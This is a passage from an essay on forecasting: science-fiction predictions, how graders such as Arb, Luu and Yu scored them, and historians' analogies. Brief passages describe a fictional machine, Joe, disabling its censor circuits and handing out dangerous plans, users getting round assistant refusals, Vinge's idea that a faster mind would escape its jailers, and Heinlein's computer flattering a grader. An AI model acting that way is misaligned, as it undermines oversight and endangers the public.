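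The case for line 4 is weaker. Platt (1965) compared such curves to the growth of a bacterial colony, which doubles with each generation until food runs short and then levels off. Observational Epidemiology's *We'll largely skip over the author's fixation on casual nudity* (2018), a blog post on the essay, objects that the graph begins around 1900, just after an extraordinary burst of invention, and that starting it twenty years earlier would have spoiled the smooth acceleration. The post attributes Heinlein's confidence to the fact that several technologies happened to be in their steep phase at once after the war.

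Heinlein's single line also combines quantities that changed at different rates. Airliners have hardly got faster since about 1960, while computing power kept growing exponentially for decades. A forecaster has to ask the question separately for each quantity and say what is being measured. Neither Heinlein nor Clarke explained how anyone could check his claim about the pace of change. Clarke told his audience that the pace of technology was doubling every ten years, which over fifty years would mean 32 times as much change rather than 8.

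Heinlein also offered the axiom that the more extravagant a prediction sounds, the more likely it is to come true. He can't have meant it literally, since in the same essay he lists time travel and manlike robots among the things people would not get soon.

A curve can suggest how much will change but not what. To predict what would change, Heinlein worked out consequences. His essay opens with a visit to a middle-class house in the year 2000. Machines filter the dust out of the air, the floors are warm, and the chairs are comfortable against bare skin, so the woman who lives there has no reason to wear clothes at home. She puts on a robe when her old-fashioned grandparent calls, and the grandparent feels slighted, because she normally dresses only for strangers and tradespeople. Heinlein dismissed these details as timid prophecy, but a reader can follow and dispute each step from heating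 to housework to manners, which the graph doesn't allow.

### "A Logic Named Joe"

Murray Leinster's short story "A Logic Named Joe" came out in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1946, a month after the US Army showed the public one of the first electronic computers, which filled a room. The story starts from a world in which every household has a "logic", a device that looks like a television with keys (Leinster, 1946). Each logic connects to a "tank", a big building that holds every known fact and every recorded broadcast, and the tanks connect to one another. People use their logics to watch programmes, make video calls, check share prices, keep accounts and do the children's homework.

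Leinster's second assumption is that a manufacturing flaw too small to measure has given one logic, which the narrator calls Joe, a kind of ambition. Joe isn't malicious. "He wants to work right," says the narrator, a repairman, and logics can do many things that nobody has thought to ask of them. So every screen in town begins to offer advice on how to do anything the user wants, and Joe switches off the censor circuits that blocked dangerous questions.

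Leinster leaves everything else as it was in 1946. Husbands lie about their pay, wives telephone the butcher, and the repairmen play cards on a slow afternoon.

Then people start asking questions. A drunk asks how to hide his drinking from his wife, patents the answer and gets rich. A researcher learns in moments how to do something his colleagues have been trying to do for thirty years. A fourteen-year-old gets plans for an excellent counterfeiting machine, and there are 54 more robberies than usual in one day. People can no longer count on keeping secrets, because any user can type in a name and read that person's age, debts and arrests.

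This leads to second-order effects. News reports of Sunday's events make more people want to try the service on Monday. The narrator's wife is furious that strangers can look her up and demands that he stop it, but first she hurries off to look up a woman across the street. People want to use the service themselves but don't want others to use it. Some users soon become more ambitious. One man asks how to bring in his favourite social system immediately, and a gang that considers itself superior asks which weapons would let it take over.

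Several institutions are now close to breaking because Joe has removed the difficulties they depended on. People had privacy because digging through records was too much trouble, and banks were fairly safe because few robbers could plan a perfect robbery. The narrator tells a technician to shut down the tank and learns that this is no longer possible. For years the tank has done the computing for every business office and recorded every business agreement, and without it people would return to "a kind of civilization we have forgotten how to run".

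Much of this now looks familiar, though some of it does not.

| In the story | Networked computers and AI assistants |
|---|---|
| A screen and keys in every home serve for entertainment, calls, news and homework | Much the same, and people also carry them |
| Home machines fetch facts from distant buildings | Phones and laptops rely on data centres |
| Anyone can look up a stranger's private life | Search engines and data brokers make some of this easy |
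| Censor circuits block dangerous questions | Developers train assistants to refuse some requests, and some users get round the refusals |
| Nobody can afford to switch the tank off | Many businesses can't operate when a large cloud provider fails |
| Logics never make mistakes and cannot lie | Assistants make mistakes, often confidently, and can mislead people |
| An accident in the factory makes one machine exceptional | Companies set out to build the most capable models they can |
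| Unplugging one machine ends the trouble | Many copies of a model run at once, and anyone can download some models |

The resemblances come mostly from the first assumption, the network, combined with ordinary curiosity, greed and jealousy, while the differences come mostly from Joe. Leinster needed a crisis that one repairman could end in an afternoon, so he put the whole danger in a single box. The repairman finds the box by asking a public logic where it is, which works only because logics have to tell the truth. Joe's motive has aged better than its origin, because a machine that does harm by being too eager to do its job is closer to what many AI safety researchers fear than a robot that hates people.

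Leinster also missed unemployment, which many people now put near the top of their worries about AI. His narrator lists what the logics have replaced, including filing clerks, secretaries and messengers, but none of these people appears in the story. Leinster considered who would lose by Joe, but not what had happened to the workers logics replaced.

In his review *A Logic Named Joe*, Robert Wilfred Franson offers the story as a reply to well-known writers who have said that science fiction missed the personal computer and the Web. It is good evidence that someone saw them coming. But readers remember this story out of thousands because it came close, so it can't show how reliable the method is.

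### Le Guin's limit

Ursula K. Le Guin's well-known denial that science fiction predicts comes from her 1976 introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness*, a novel about a planet whose people have no fixed sex. She begins by comparing writers who extend a present trend to scientists who feed mice large doses of a food additive to learn what small amounts will do to people over many years. The scientists nearly always find cancer, she complains, and the writers arrive somewhere between the loss of all liberty and the end of life on Earth.

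Le Guin preferred the thought-experiment, in which a writer says "let's say this or that is such and so" and sees what happens. Heinlein's graph extends a trend, while Leinster's story mostly supposes something new. Critics sometimes call these methods extrapolation and speculation, though *Extrapolation and Speculation* (2014), a chapter in an Oxford handbook, notes that neither word has a fixed meaning. Le Guin thought even a thought-experiment was about the present. "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive," she wrote, and she used her people without a fixed sex to describe something already true of human beings.

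A story can also seem to come true when its writer never meant to predict anything. Scientific American's *Science Fiction* describes a story its author once published, in which a research centre spreads false ideas through the internet and television to see how they travel. The story seems to foresee fake news, but the author meant it as a parody of fad diets and Elvis sightings. *Science Fiction* says that most successful predictions in the genre are accidents like this one.

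As an account of what novelists are trying to do, Le Guin's claim is probably right for most of them. It doesn't follow that their stories contain nothing a forecaster can use. To "see what happens" is to say that if the premise were true, certain things would follow, and that can be correct or mistaken. The probability of some effect *E*, given a possible invention *N*, is

P(*E*) = P(*N*) × P(*E* if *N*) + P(not *N*) × P(*E* if not *N*).

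Suppose a reader in 1946 thought there was a 20% chance of home computer networks by the end of the century. Leinster's story might have persuaded this reader that if the networks came, there was a 70% chance that people would lose much of their privacy. If the reader put that chance at 10% without the networks, the overall chance would be 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 22%. The story supports only the 70% estimate. It contains no evidence that the networks will come, so the reader has to get the 20% from somewhere else.

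The novelist Ken Liu's *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future* (2026) shows how hard that part is. Around 1900, about 40% of American cars ran on steam, 38% on electricity and 22% on petrol. Steam was quiet and well understood, electric cars were clean and easy to drive, and petrol cars were noisy and could injure the person cranking the engine. A sensible observer would have bet on steam or electricity. Historians have since proposed hundreds of plausible reasons why petrol won, and Liu concludes that a writer living before the breakthrough can only guess.

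But much of Asimov's 1880 story doesn't depend on the engine. Any cheap and reliable car would have led to suburbs, paved roads and fatal accidents, whereas the oil industry depended on petrol winning. So a reader who can't tell which version of a technology will succeed can still take seriously the consequences that all the versions share.

Le Guin conceded that extrapolation is one element in science fiction and that an artist may occasionally be a seer. Her emphasis on description also helps explain why Leinster did well. He described how people around him behaved when they could pry, cheat or get rich, and then imagined them doing it with a new machine. That method works as long as people like them make the decisions.

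### Vinge's wall

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that science-fiction writers might soon stop extrapolating from invented premises. He predicted that technology would produce minds more intelligent than any human being, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Those minds would then set the speed and direction of progress. He said that writers who try to imagine specific technologies had been the first to notice this coming. They felt "an opaque wall across the future", which had once been millions of years off and was now close.

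To work out who uses an invention and what they do next, a writer imagines being in a character's position, and nobody can do that for a mind far better than their own. Vinge had run into this problem early in his career, when he sent John W. Campbell a story about a superhumanly intelligent person. Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Many writers agreed. According to Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, a profile of Vinge, many of the genre's leading authors had become unwilling to speculate more than twenty years ahead. Clarke had said something similar in his lecture. He expected ultra-intelligent machines by about 2001 and warned that once they arrived "all bets are off", but he still went on to forecast life in 2001 without them.

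Vinge himself reasoned a little about what lay past the wall. He distinguished *weak* superhumanity, a mind like ours running much faster, from *strong* superhumanity, which is better in kind. He reasoned quite confidently about the weak sort, arguing that if jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you locked you in a house, you would eventually find a way out. For the strong sort, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. He still offered some guesses, for example that the new minds might keep human-level ones for routine jobs, and that people might fare as animals now do among people.

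These guesses are vague but still informative, because we can often predict an outcome without predicting how it will come about. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, or the beginner would play just as well, but can still predict who will win. In the same way, someone might reasonably predict that a much more intelligent agent will get what it wants, and have no idea how. The prediction is useful only to someone who knows what the agent wants.

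Leinster got past a smaller version of the wall. Joe works out things that no human has managed to discover, and Leinster couldn't work them out either, so he made up the name of a poison and described a device for stealing gold that no one could understand afterwards. He gave Joe one simple aim and spent the story on how ordinary people reacted to Joe's answers. A writer can keep doing this while people still ask the questions and act on the answers. It gets much harder once machines choose the questions too, and a forecaster faces the same difficulty at that point.

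Iain M. Banks went further in his *Culture* novels, in which vastly intelligent machines called Minds run a society for the benefit of people. Many readers find the books convincing, but the Minds talk and joke like clever people because a clever person wrote their lines, and readers can't tell whether a real Mind would be anything like them. Banks proved Vinge wrong if Vinge meant that nobody can write a persuasive story about such minds, but no novel has yet refuted him if he meant that nobody can write one with good grounds for thinking it accurate.

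In a later version of the essay, Vinge admitted that science-fiction writers had "a bag of tricks" for keeping superhuman machines out of their plots. He used one in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where the laws of physics allow such minds only in the outer regions of the galaxy, and the human characters live further in. When a space adventure shows people still in charge in the far future, the reason may be only that the author needed someone to write about.

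## Scoring the predictions of science-fiction writers

Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein made forecasts in essays and interviews, and most of the years they had in mind have passed. In 2022 a small consultancy called Arb Research graded several hundred of those forecasts. Between 28% and 47% came true, depending on the writer and on how the grader treats doubtful cases. Many cases are doubtful because people who write about the future seldom word their forecasts so that they can be graded.

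### What makes an old prediction checkable

People who think long-range forecasting works tend to list old forecasts that look prescient, and skeptics tend to list failures. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, instead looked for studies that had graded large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He reports in the foundation's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he found a few and paid for another, which was to cover at least 400 forecasts. He concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of them.

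Many old forecasts have no date, so a prediction such as "people will live on Mars" can never be shown false, because it could still happen later. Others have a date but are too vague to score. In 1964 forecasters expected a central data store with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The early internet met that forecast on time if "wide access" means thousands of people, but the forecast was decades too early if it means billions. Forecasters that year also predicted "reliable" weather forecasts by 1988 without saying how accurate they would have to be to count as reliable.

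Exact numbers make a forecast easier to score, but graders still have to decide how much error to allow. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the real figure was about 370. A strict grader would mark that wrong, while a lenient one would note that the level was about 327 when the forecasters wrote, so they had foreseen a large rise and overestimated it by about a quarter. Sometimes the records are also inadequate. A 1967 forecast said that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Muehlhauser's graders found two sources to check it against, but the two disagreed substantially, and one counted only from age 15.

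A grader also has to know how hard each prediction was. The economist Bryan Caplan at one point had won all 23 of his public bets that had come due, largely by betting against people who had made extreme claims. That shows good judgement about which bets to take, but it would be odd to call him a better forecaster than someone who got half of a list of surprising inventions right. Ideally a grader would compare each forecast with what a simple method would have produced at the time, such as extending the recent trend in a straight line or polling educated people. Hardly anyone collected such comparisons, so later graders have to guess what the simple methods would have predicted.

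Confidence matters too, at least for judging the forecaster. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they gave each forecast a 50% chance and badly if they gave each one 90%. Most old forecasters didn't give probabilities.

Finally, the grader needs a sample of predictions that nobody chose because they came true. "A Logic Named Joe" fails this test, as would any list of science fiction's most famous successful predictions.

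### The Big Three

The Arb study began as an attempt to get such a sample. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. The economist Tyler Cowen responded to such arguments by asking how well past thinkers had predicted the future, and warned against choosing people who were famous for having been right. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted people who had thought reasonably hard about future technology but were famous for something else. He vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", googled the phrase and took the names that came up.

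He then commissioned Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb to find and grade the three men's predictions, which took about eight weeks. They gathered every digital copy they could find of the writers' books, essays and interviews. This came to 475 files, or about a third of the nonfiction the three produced. They searched the files for predictions with software and by reading, and hired contractors to help grade them.

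The study left out fiction, so it can't show whether science-fiction stories come true, only whether their writers forecast well when they spoke for themselves. It counted Heinlein's essay "Where To?" but not his novels.

Each prediction got four marks:

- how many years ahead it looked, using the author's average where he gave no date;
- whether it was right, wrong, or ambiguous, with near misses going into the ambiguous group;
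- whether it concerned what technology could do, its interaction with the economy, or its interaction with culture (Arb dropped predictions that had nothing to do with technology);
- how difficult it was, from 1 for something people already knew, through 3 for a speculative idea that followed an existing trend, to 5 for a prescient idea with no trend behind it.

The table below uses Karnofsky's counts, which leave out the very few predictions for less than thirty years ahead. He did not publish separate counts for easier predictions or for economic and cultural effects, so those rows were calculated by subtraction.

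| Predictions that came true | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those graded right or wrong | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| The same, counting ambiguous ones and near misses as wrong | 23 of 66 (35%) | 129 of 325 (40%) | 19 of 67 (28%) |
| What technology could do | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Effects involving the economy or culture | 12 of 37 (32%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
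| Easier (difficulty 1–3) | 13 of 31 (42%) | 115 of 253 (45%) | 18 of 43 (42%) |
| Difficult (difficulty 4–5) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

The three writers did almost equally well on the easier predictions. Heinlein's poor record comes from the difficult ones, where he was right once in 17 attempts.

Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the difficult predictions than on the easier ones, which is strange if the marks really measure difficulty. The graders knew how things had turned out, so they may have been readier to call a prediction "prescient" when it came true, which would raise the success rate of the top category. The sample is also small enough for luck to explain the gap.

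A crude way to compare a writer's impressive predictions with the embarrassing ones is to take the ratio of difficult predictions that came true to easier ones that failed. That ratio is 10 to 18 for Asimov, 14 to 138 for Clarke and 1 to 25 for Heinlein. The comparison is a little unfair to all three, because a failed prediction of difficulty 3 is hardly embarrassing.

All three also did worse on social and economic effects than on the technology itself. That is discouraging, because Asimov himself thought effects such as the traffic jam were the thing worth foreseeing. But this doesn't show that the writers reasoned badly from inventions to their effects. A forecast about the effects of household robots fails if the robots never come, however sensible the reasoning, and Arb's marks don't distinguish bad reasoning about effects from a wrong prediction about the technology.

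### Hits and misses

Asimov's best-known forecasts come from his 1964 article about a world's fair in 2014, which never took place. He correctly predicted that by 2014 "only unmanned ships will have landed on Mars", with a crewed expedition being planned. He also expected people to use the screens of their telephones to study documents and read passages from books, a prediction Karnofsky thought would have been impressive even in 2004. In the same article he predicted ground vehicles travelling a foot or two off the road, and an exhibit at the fair in which a slowly turning transparent cube showed life-size ballet in three dimensions.

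Scientific American reviewed Asimov's 1964 forecasts and attributed several of the failures to a lack of will or courage rather than to technical obstacles. For example, Asimov expected a worldwide campaign for birth control and underestimated how strongly people would keep opposing contraception. New technologies almost always arrived later than he imagined, and he did not foresee the internet.

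Clarke predicted in 1964 that communications satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, and do business from Bali as easily as from London. He was right in 1950 that the first spacecraft to inspect the planets would be unmanned and would not try to land. But he wrote in 1949 that there would be robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983, and in 1960 that huge fusion-powered factories might be extracting copper and other metals from the sea by the end of the century. Karnofsky was less impressed by Clarke's successes than by Asimov's, because many of Clarke's amounted to saying that progress wouldn't be too exciting.

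Some of Heinlein's correct predictions deserve little credit. He predicted that nobody would have invented time travel. He also predicted that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, but Karnofsky found another piece in which Heinlein said that medicine would conquer colds, cancer and tooth decay. One of his better forecasts was that scientists would know a great deal about the brain by 2000 without having explained consciousness.

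### Is that a good record?

Karnofsky judged the three writers' overall record "fine", about as good as a reasonably thoughtful person's record at most things. He called Asimov quite impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein unserious. He also pointed out that they had put very little effort into their predictions, giving no probabilities and hardly any reasoning, whereas people who forecast advanced AI now survey hundreds of researchers and write long reports weighing the arguments. If novelists' casual remarks come true nearly half the time, he argued, these more careful forecasts deserve to be taken seriously.

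He also admitted that there was no agreed standard for "fine", and his comparisons don't supply one. Two earlier studies of long-range forecasts found accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, but these are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. A closer comparison is *The Year 2000*, in which the professional futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. A later assessment judged about 45% of the book's forecasts accurate, almost the same as Clarke's rate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of their estimates, so Open Philanthropy considered them badly overconfident. It allowed that they might have meant something weaker, which would make them less overconfident.

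By this rough comparison, the novelists did about as well as the professionals, and most of them wisely did not attach numbers to their predictions.

Arb had offered to pay for every correction it accepted, and readers soon disputed some of the grades. One challenged the grade for Heinlein's forecast that a continent-wide radar network and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb had marked the forecast correct, apparently because planes have autopilots. The reader pointed out that Heinlein meant a central computer flying the planes. Arb agreed, moved the forecast to "ambiguous" and paid ten dollars, though the reader thought it should be marked wrong.

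Arb's grader and the reader both read another prediction carefully but never agreed on what it meant. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, cash on delivery. The grader took this to mean cheap trips for ordinary customers and marked it wrong. The reader took it to mean that the technology would be ready for anyone willing to fund it, which could well be right.

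### Letting a machine do the grading

When careful people disagree about how to score a prediction, an automated grader might help, if only because it is cheap and doesn't get tired. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes an attempt by Jonny Spicer, who works at the research group Sage, to build one with OpenAI's language models. He first tried Asimov's article about the world's fair, but the software kept rejecting the text, even after he removed the references to thermonuclear war, so he used a piece Asimov had written for the *Toronto Star* instead.

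The first model Spicer tried, GPT-4o, found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article on different runs. A newer one, o1, found between 12 and 17. On a typical run, o1 listed 15, which covered 10 of the 14 that Arb had found. The four it missed concerned fertility rates, policies to reduce births, a space station and a return to the moon. Spicer guessed that the model had left out the first two because they weren't about technology and had included the other two in its broader predictions about space.

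The model gave 7 of the 10 matched predictions the same score as Arb. That is better than guesswork, since two graders choosing at random among three marks would agree on 7 or more only about 2% of the time. But a sample of ten is too small to distinguish a mediocre grader from an excellent one. A model that agreed with Arb half the time in the long run would match 7 or more of Arb's scores in about one test in six, and a model that agreed nine times out of ten would match 7 or fewer in about one test in fourteen.

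Spicer had also adjusted his instructions several times to bring the model's grades closer to Arb's, which were more generous, so their agreement is a poor check on whether Arb's grades were right. The exercise was a sensible first step in saving labour, but it wouldn't have shortened the slowest part of the original project, finding and preparing the texts, which took five of Arb's eight person-weeks.

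### A much harsher marker

Spicer warns that some people dispute this kind of subjective grading altogether, and refers readers to the software engineer Dan Luu, who graded a different group, drawn from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Luu marked their predictions as written. Ray Kurzweil, who is famous for predicting that machines will soon surpass people, got 4 out of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% on the predictions in roughly the first half of a 1997 book. Among those whose predictions were definite enough to score, the business writer Patrick Dixon did best, with 10%.

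Luu thought Arb was far too lenient. Arb had marked some statements right that only said something "may well" happen, and others that merely expected an existing trend to grow a little. Luu would not have scored either kind. He also objected that Karnofsky left near misses out of the calculation, when they should count as misses. The second row of the table counts them as misses, but it also counts the truly ambiguous forecasts as wrong, which Luu would not have done. Together these changes lower the three writers' scores by 3 to 9 percentage points. Luu accepted that the writers would still be well ahead of his futurists after a correction like this.

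How near misses are scored matters in other records too. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, ends with predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partial hits count for half, and 59% if partial hits are left out of the total, as Karnofsky left out Arb's.

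Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy vary much more than that. He has claimed 86%. Karnofsky cites an assessment of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 that found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. He also cites a later assessment, of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, in which the false outnumbered the true by almost three to one. But the later figures add up the votes of volunteers who each chose which predictions to grade. When Luu instead averaged the votes for each prediction, only 3 out of 105 came out as plainly true. These counts don't all cover the same predictions, and Kurzweil may have done better at ten years than at twenty. Even so, readers who see a single percentage for a famous futurist should check who did the scoring.

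Luu also looked for people who had done well. His examples include Steve Yegge, a programmer who made nine scorable predictions about the software industry in 2004 and got about half of them right, and the Microsoft executives who foresaw in internal memos in the 1990s that the web browser would become more important than any operating system. These people knew their field in detail and reviewed their own mistakes. Yegge graded his predictions more harshly than Luu had. The futurists mostly took one or two big ideas, usually exponential growth, applied them to subjects they knew only superficially, and afterward remembered mainly their successes.

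This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence against the futurists. Luu chose the good predictors from memory because they had been right, which is what Cowen warned against. They also had an easier job than a novelist guessing about family life in fifty years, because they were writing about their own industry and Yegge mostly looked only five or ten years ahead. Still, the explanation fits Heinlein's own demand that science fiction rest on adequate knowledge of the real world, a standard that many of his forecasts about space travel did not meet.

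### Were the three writers a fair sample?

A reader named Chris Lons doubted that Karnofsky had avoided selection bias. Critics decide over decades who belongs to a Big Three, and they may drop writers whose predictions have come to look ridiculous. If so, anyone still on the list was bound to be a fairly good forecaster.

Heinlein's record counts against this, since it didn't keep him off the list. Clarke's inclusion is open to a simpler objection, because Karnofsky wanted people who weren't known for their forecasts and Clarke had published a book of them, *Profiles of the Future*. The surviving texts may also be a biased sample, since Arb could use only digitised texts and publishers are more likely to reprint an essay that has aged well.

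Probably none of this would turn "fine" into "hopeless", but it means the figures for Asimov and Clarke are more likely to be too high than too low as estimates of how well a thoughtful person does by guessing. Asimov's 44% is also based on only 52 predictions. Even if they were a random sample of his forecasts, the true figure could be anywhere from about 32% to 58%.

Karnofsky's inference from these three men's record to forecasts about AI is the weakest part of his argument. Most of the predictions Arb graded were about particular devices or projects, such as a telephone with a screen. A success rate on those may not carry over to a claim that one technology will change everything, which belongs to a different and much smaller reference class. The study does show that long-range predictions about technology are not always worthless, since Clarke alone got 85 right about what technology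 could do.

### Scoring the stories

Fiction is harder to score, because a novelist doesn't claim that the events in a novel will happen. In Asimov's story "Everest", no climber ever conquers the mountain. According to the Big Issue, it came out seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top, and Asimov liked to bring it up when denying that he could predict the future. Ken Liu says that the genre as a whole has an "abysmal record" of accurate prediction, but nobody has counted how many of its predictions came true.

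In November 2026 the writer James Yu measured how closely well-known stories about AI resemble what happened. Yu's *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (2026) divides the real history of AI into 15 features and gives each story 0 to 5 points for every feature. Five features concern how people built AI (whether it learned from human feedback, for example), six what it could do, and four how it reached the public. Yu then combined each story's points into a score out of 100.

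| Rank | Work | How people built it (out of 10) | What it could do (out of 10) | How people used it (out of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) | 6.8 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 65 |
| 2 | Ken Liu, "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) | 7.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 62 |
| 3 | Kim Stanley Robinson, *Aurora* (2015) | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 61 |
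| 4 | Robert Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 61 |
| 5 | William Hertling, *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | 6.8 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 60 |

Chiang's novella follows Ana and Derek, who work for Blue Gamma, a company that sells software creatures called *digients* as companions. Ana and Derek raise the digients in a virtual world called Data Earth. The digients start out knowing very little and slowly learn to talk and reason as Ana and Derek teach, reward and correct them. Then Blue Gamma fails and Data Earth grows old. The digients' owners can't afford to move them to a newer platform, and Ana and Derek spend much of the story looking for money to keep them running.

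Yu gives Chiang's "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" full marks for human feedback, repeated improvement, and the economics, and points out that Chiang considers training one useful assistant and then selling copies of it. Chiang reached these predictions by Asimov's third route. If a company sells minds made of software, they will need maintenance and paying customers, like other software, and somebody will be left with them when the company closes. Chiang could work this out without knowing how engineers would build such a mind. He did not predict the method that worked, which was to train one enormous model on a vast quantity of text. His digients instead need years of individual upbringing.

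He wasn't trying to forecast, either. In the *Los Angeles Review of Books* interview "Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem", he says that most of his stories are prompted by philosophical questions, many of them old, and that recent research has had no clear effect on his fiction.

Heinlein's fourth place is surprising after his weaker showing in the Arb study. In his novel, a computer called Mike can run the engineering of a lunar colony but can't tell whether a joke is funny. A technician offers to sort Mike's jokes into categories, such as funny once and funny forever, so that Mike can work out the rule from examples. A second person grades the same jokes separately, and when the two disagree, Mike tends to side with her. Yu interprets this as Mike learning from human judgement, with a hint of telling the second grader what she wants to hear. Chatbot developers now train their models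 on people's ratings and struggle with the same tendency. Heinlein might have done better in the Arb study if it had counted novels.

But the ranking is one person's opinion, and small changes would reorder it. Only five points separate first place from fifth. The published totals fit a weighting of about 40% for how people built AI, 35% for what it could do and 25% for how people used it. If all three counted equally, the novel *Avogadro Corp*, about an email program that learns which words get the reply its user wants, would overtake the three works between it and Chiang's. If only abilities counted, Heinlein would easily beat Chiang.

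The ranking has deeper problems as a record of prediction. Yu chose the features after seeing how AI had developed, and applied them to stories that people already remembered. Liu's story came out in 2020, three years after the invention behind today's language models, so he had less to foresee than Heinlein. A story gains points for each resemblance but loses none for the things it describes that never happened. Arb counted failures as well as successes, so its percentages measure accuracy in a way that Yu's scores don't. To test stories the same way, someone would have to collect all the stories, good and bad, that share a premise that later came true, and count how many of the consequences they described followed.

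Yu's search for what the stories missed is more informative, because he was looking for a success and couldn't find one. No work he knew from before 2017 clearly described the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, which learns how much weight to give each word in a passage when interpreting the others. Novelists could hardly be expected to describe that design. The more striking omission is the order of events, in which chatbots that huge numbers of people use every day led within a few years to agents that find new results in mathematics. All five of the top works score zero for research discoveries. Joe, in Leinster's 1946 story, did make discoveries, but a manufacturing flaw let him do so from his first day.

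## Testing predictions drawn from history

Arb could grade Asimov's and Clarke's predictions because both said, more or less plainly, what would happen. Historians who comment on the present seldom do that, and some deny that they are forecasting at all, so anyone who wants to score them first has to decide whether they made any predictions.

### Are historical analogies theories?

The economist Noah Smith and the historian Bret Devereaux argued about testing predictions drawn from history on their blogs in August 2022. Historians had become prominent commentators on American politics, and Smith thought nobody was checking what they said. His main example, in Noahpinion's *On the wisdom of the historians*, was Devereaux's article about the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Devereaux, who studies the ancient Mediterranean, had written that Greek cities tried self-government hundreds of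 times over several centuries, and concluded that "Would-be tyrants keep trying until they succeed."

Smith treated that sentence as a theory because it implies a prediction about Donald Trump. It could also be false, since Richard Nixon resigned and left politics, and a number of dictators have given up power. Smith wanted someone to search the historical record for traits that would have let observers predict who would try again and who would stop. Until someone does, he argued, readers should treat historians' lessons for the present as punditry.

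Some historians had already replied to Smith on Twitter that they only describe the past. He compared them to the makers of what the finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer calls a *chameleon*, a model that its makers defend as a mere thought experiment even though people apply it to the real world.

Smith also complained that some historians infer causes from timing. Ed Baptist and Sven Beckert have argued that American slavery was crucial in starting the Industrial Revolution. Slave-grown cotton did supply the early mills, but Smith said these historians refused to consider whether industry would have grown without it. Economic historians are still studying that question. Smith thought slavery had probably held capitalism back, then added a note about a new paper which found that British regions with closer ties to the slave economy industrialised slightly faster. The complaint matters for forecasting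 because an analogy built on the wrong cause will mislead, however closely the two cases match.

In a long, cross reply, ACOUP's *New Acquisitions*, Devereaux said that Smith had left out the article's caveats, such as its warning about comparing societies so far apart in time, and that editors of short articles routinely cut words like "sometimes". Smith had written similar columns himself, including one that argued from the single case of Franklin Roosevelt that a president may need two crises to transform the country.

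Devereaux's more serious argument was about what historians can know. He said that when they write about the present, they are trained to claim only that something similar happened before and led to a certain result, so the same result may follow now. He called this "an acknowledgement of possibility" and not a prediction. Historians don't attach a probability, because they think unknown factors would swamp any calculation.

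He also doubted that the tests Smith wanted could be very reliable, since researchers first have to turn the past into numbers. Political scientists have found that democracies rarely fight each other, and Devereaux thinks there is some truth to this. But the original study counted the United States as a democracy from 1776 and Britain only from 1832. The War of 1812 therefore doesn't count against the finding, although Britain had an elected parliament and the United States held slaves. Similarly, a map of all known battles makes the Mongolian steppe look peaceful because people there left almost no written records.

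Smith was right that these are predictions. Devereaux concluded that some concern about a repeat attempt was warranted, which is true only if the chance of one is high enough to worry about. One commenter on Devereaux's blog pointed out that Trump could also declare himself king of Antarctica, which nobody warns against. Singling out one of the countless things that could happen already involves judging its probability. A historian who makes that judgement but says only that something "may" happen has made a claim that can't be checked, as Musk did with his forecast about AI.

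Devereaux was right about the difficulty, as his own example shows. To test the claim about tyrants, a researcher would list every Greek who tried to seize a city and failed, then count how many tried again. Peisistratos is easy to classify, because he twice lost power in Athens and kept it the third time. Cylon, who failed there some seventy years earlier, is harder, because Thucydides wrote that he escaped, while Herodotus implies that his enemies killed him. Ancient writers also had little reason to mention men who failed once and went home quietly, so a count of the recorded cases would exaggerate how persistent would-be tyrants were.

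Devereaux went too far in suggesting that no check on past events is a real test and that Smith would have to wait for new tyrants to test his claim. A researcher can build a theory from some past cases and test it on others not used to build it. Devereaux himself says political scientists do this, often usefully. Historians can also give a number when they are uncertain. One who knows very little could honestly answer "somewhere between 10% and 40%," and someone could score that estimate later.

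### How a lesson changes a forecast

In July 1950 President Truman asked Congress to send troops to South Korea, citing "the fateful lesson of the 1930's", that appeasement leads to war. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) ran four experiments with a total of 1,282 people to test whether such lessons alter what people expect.

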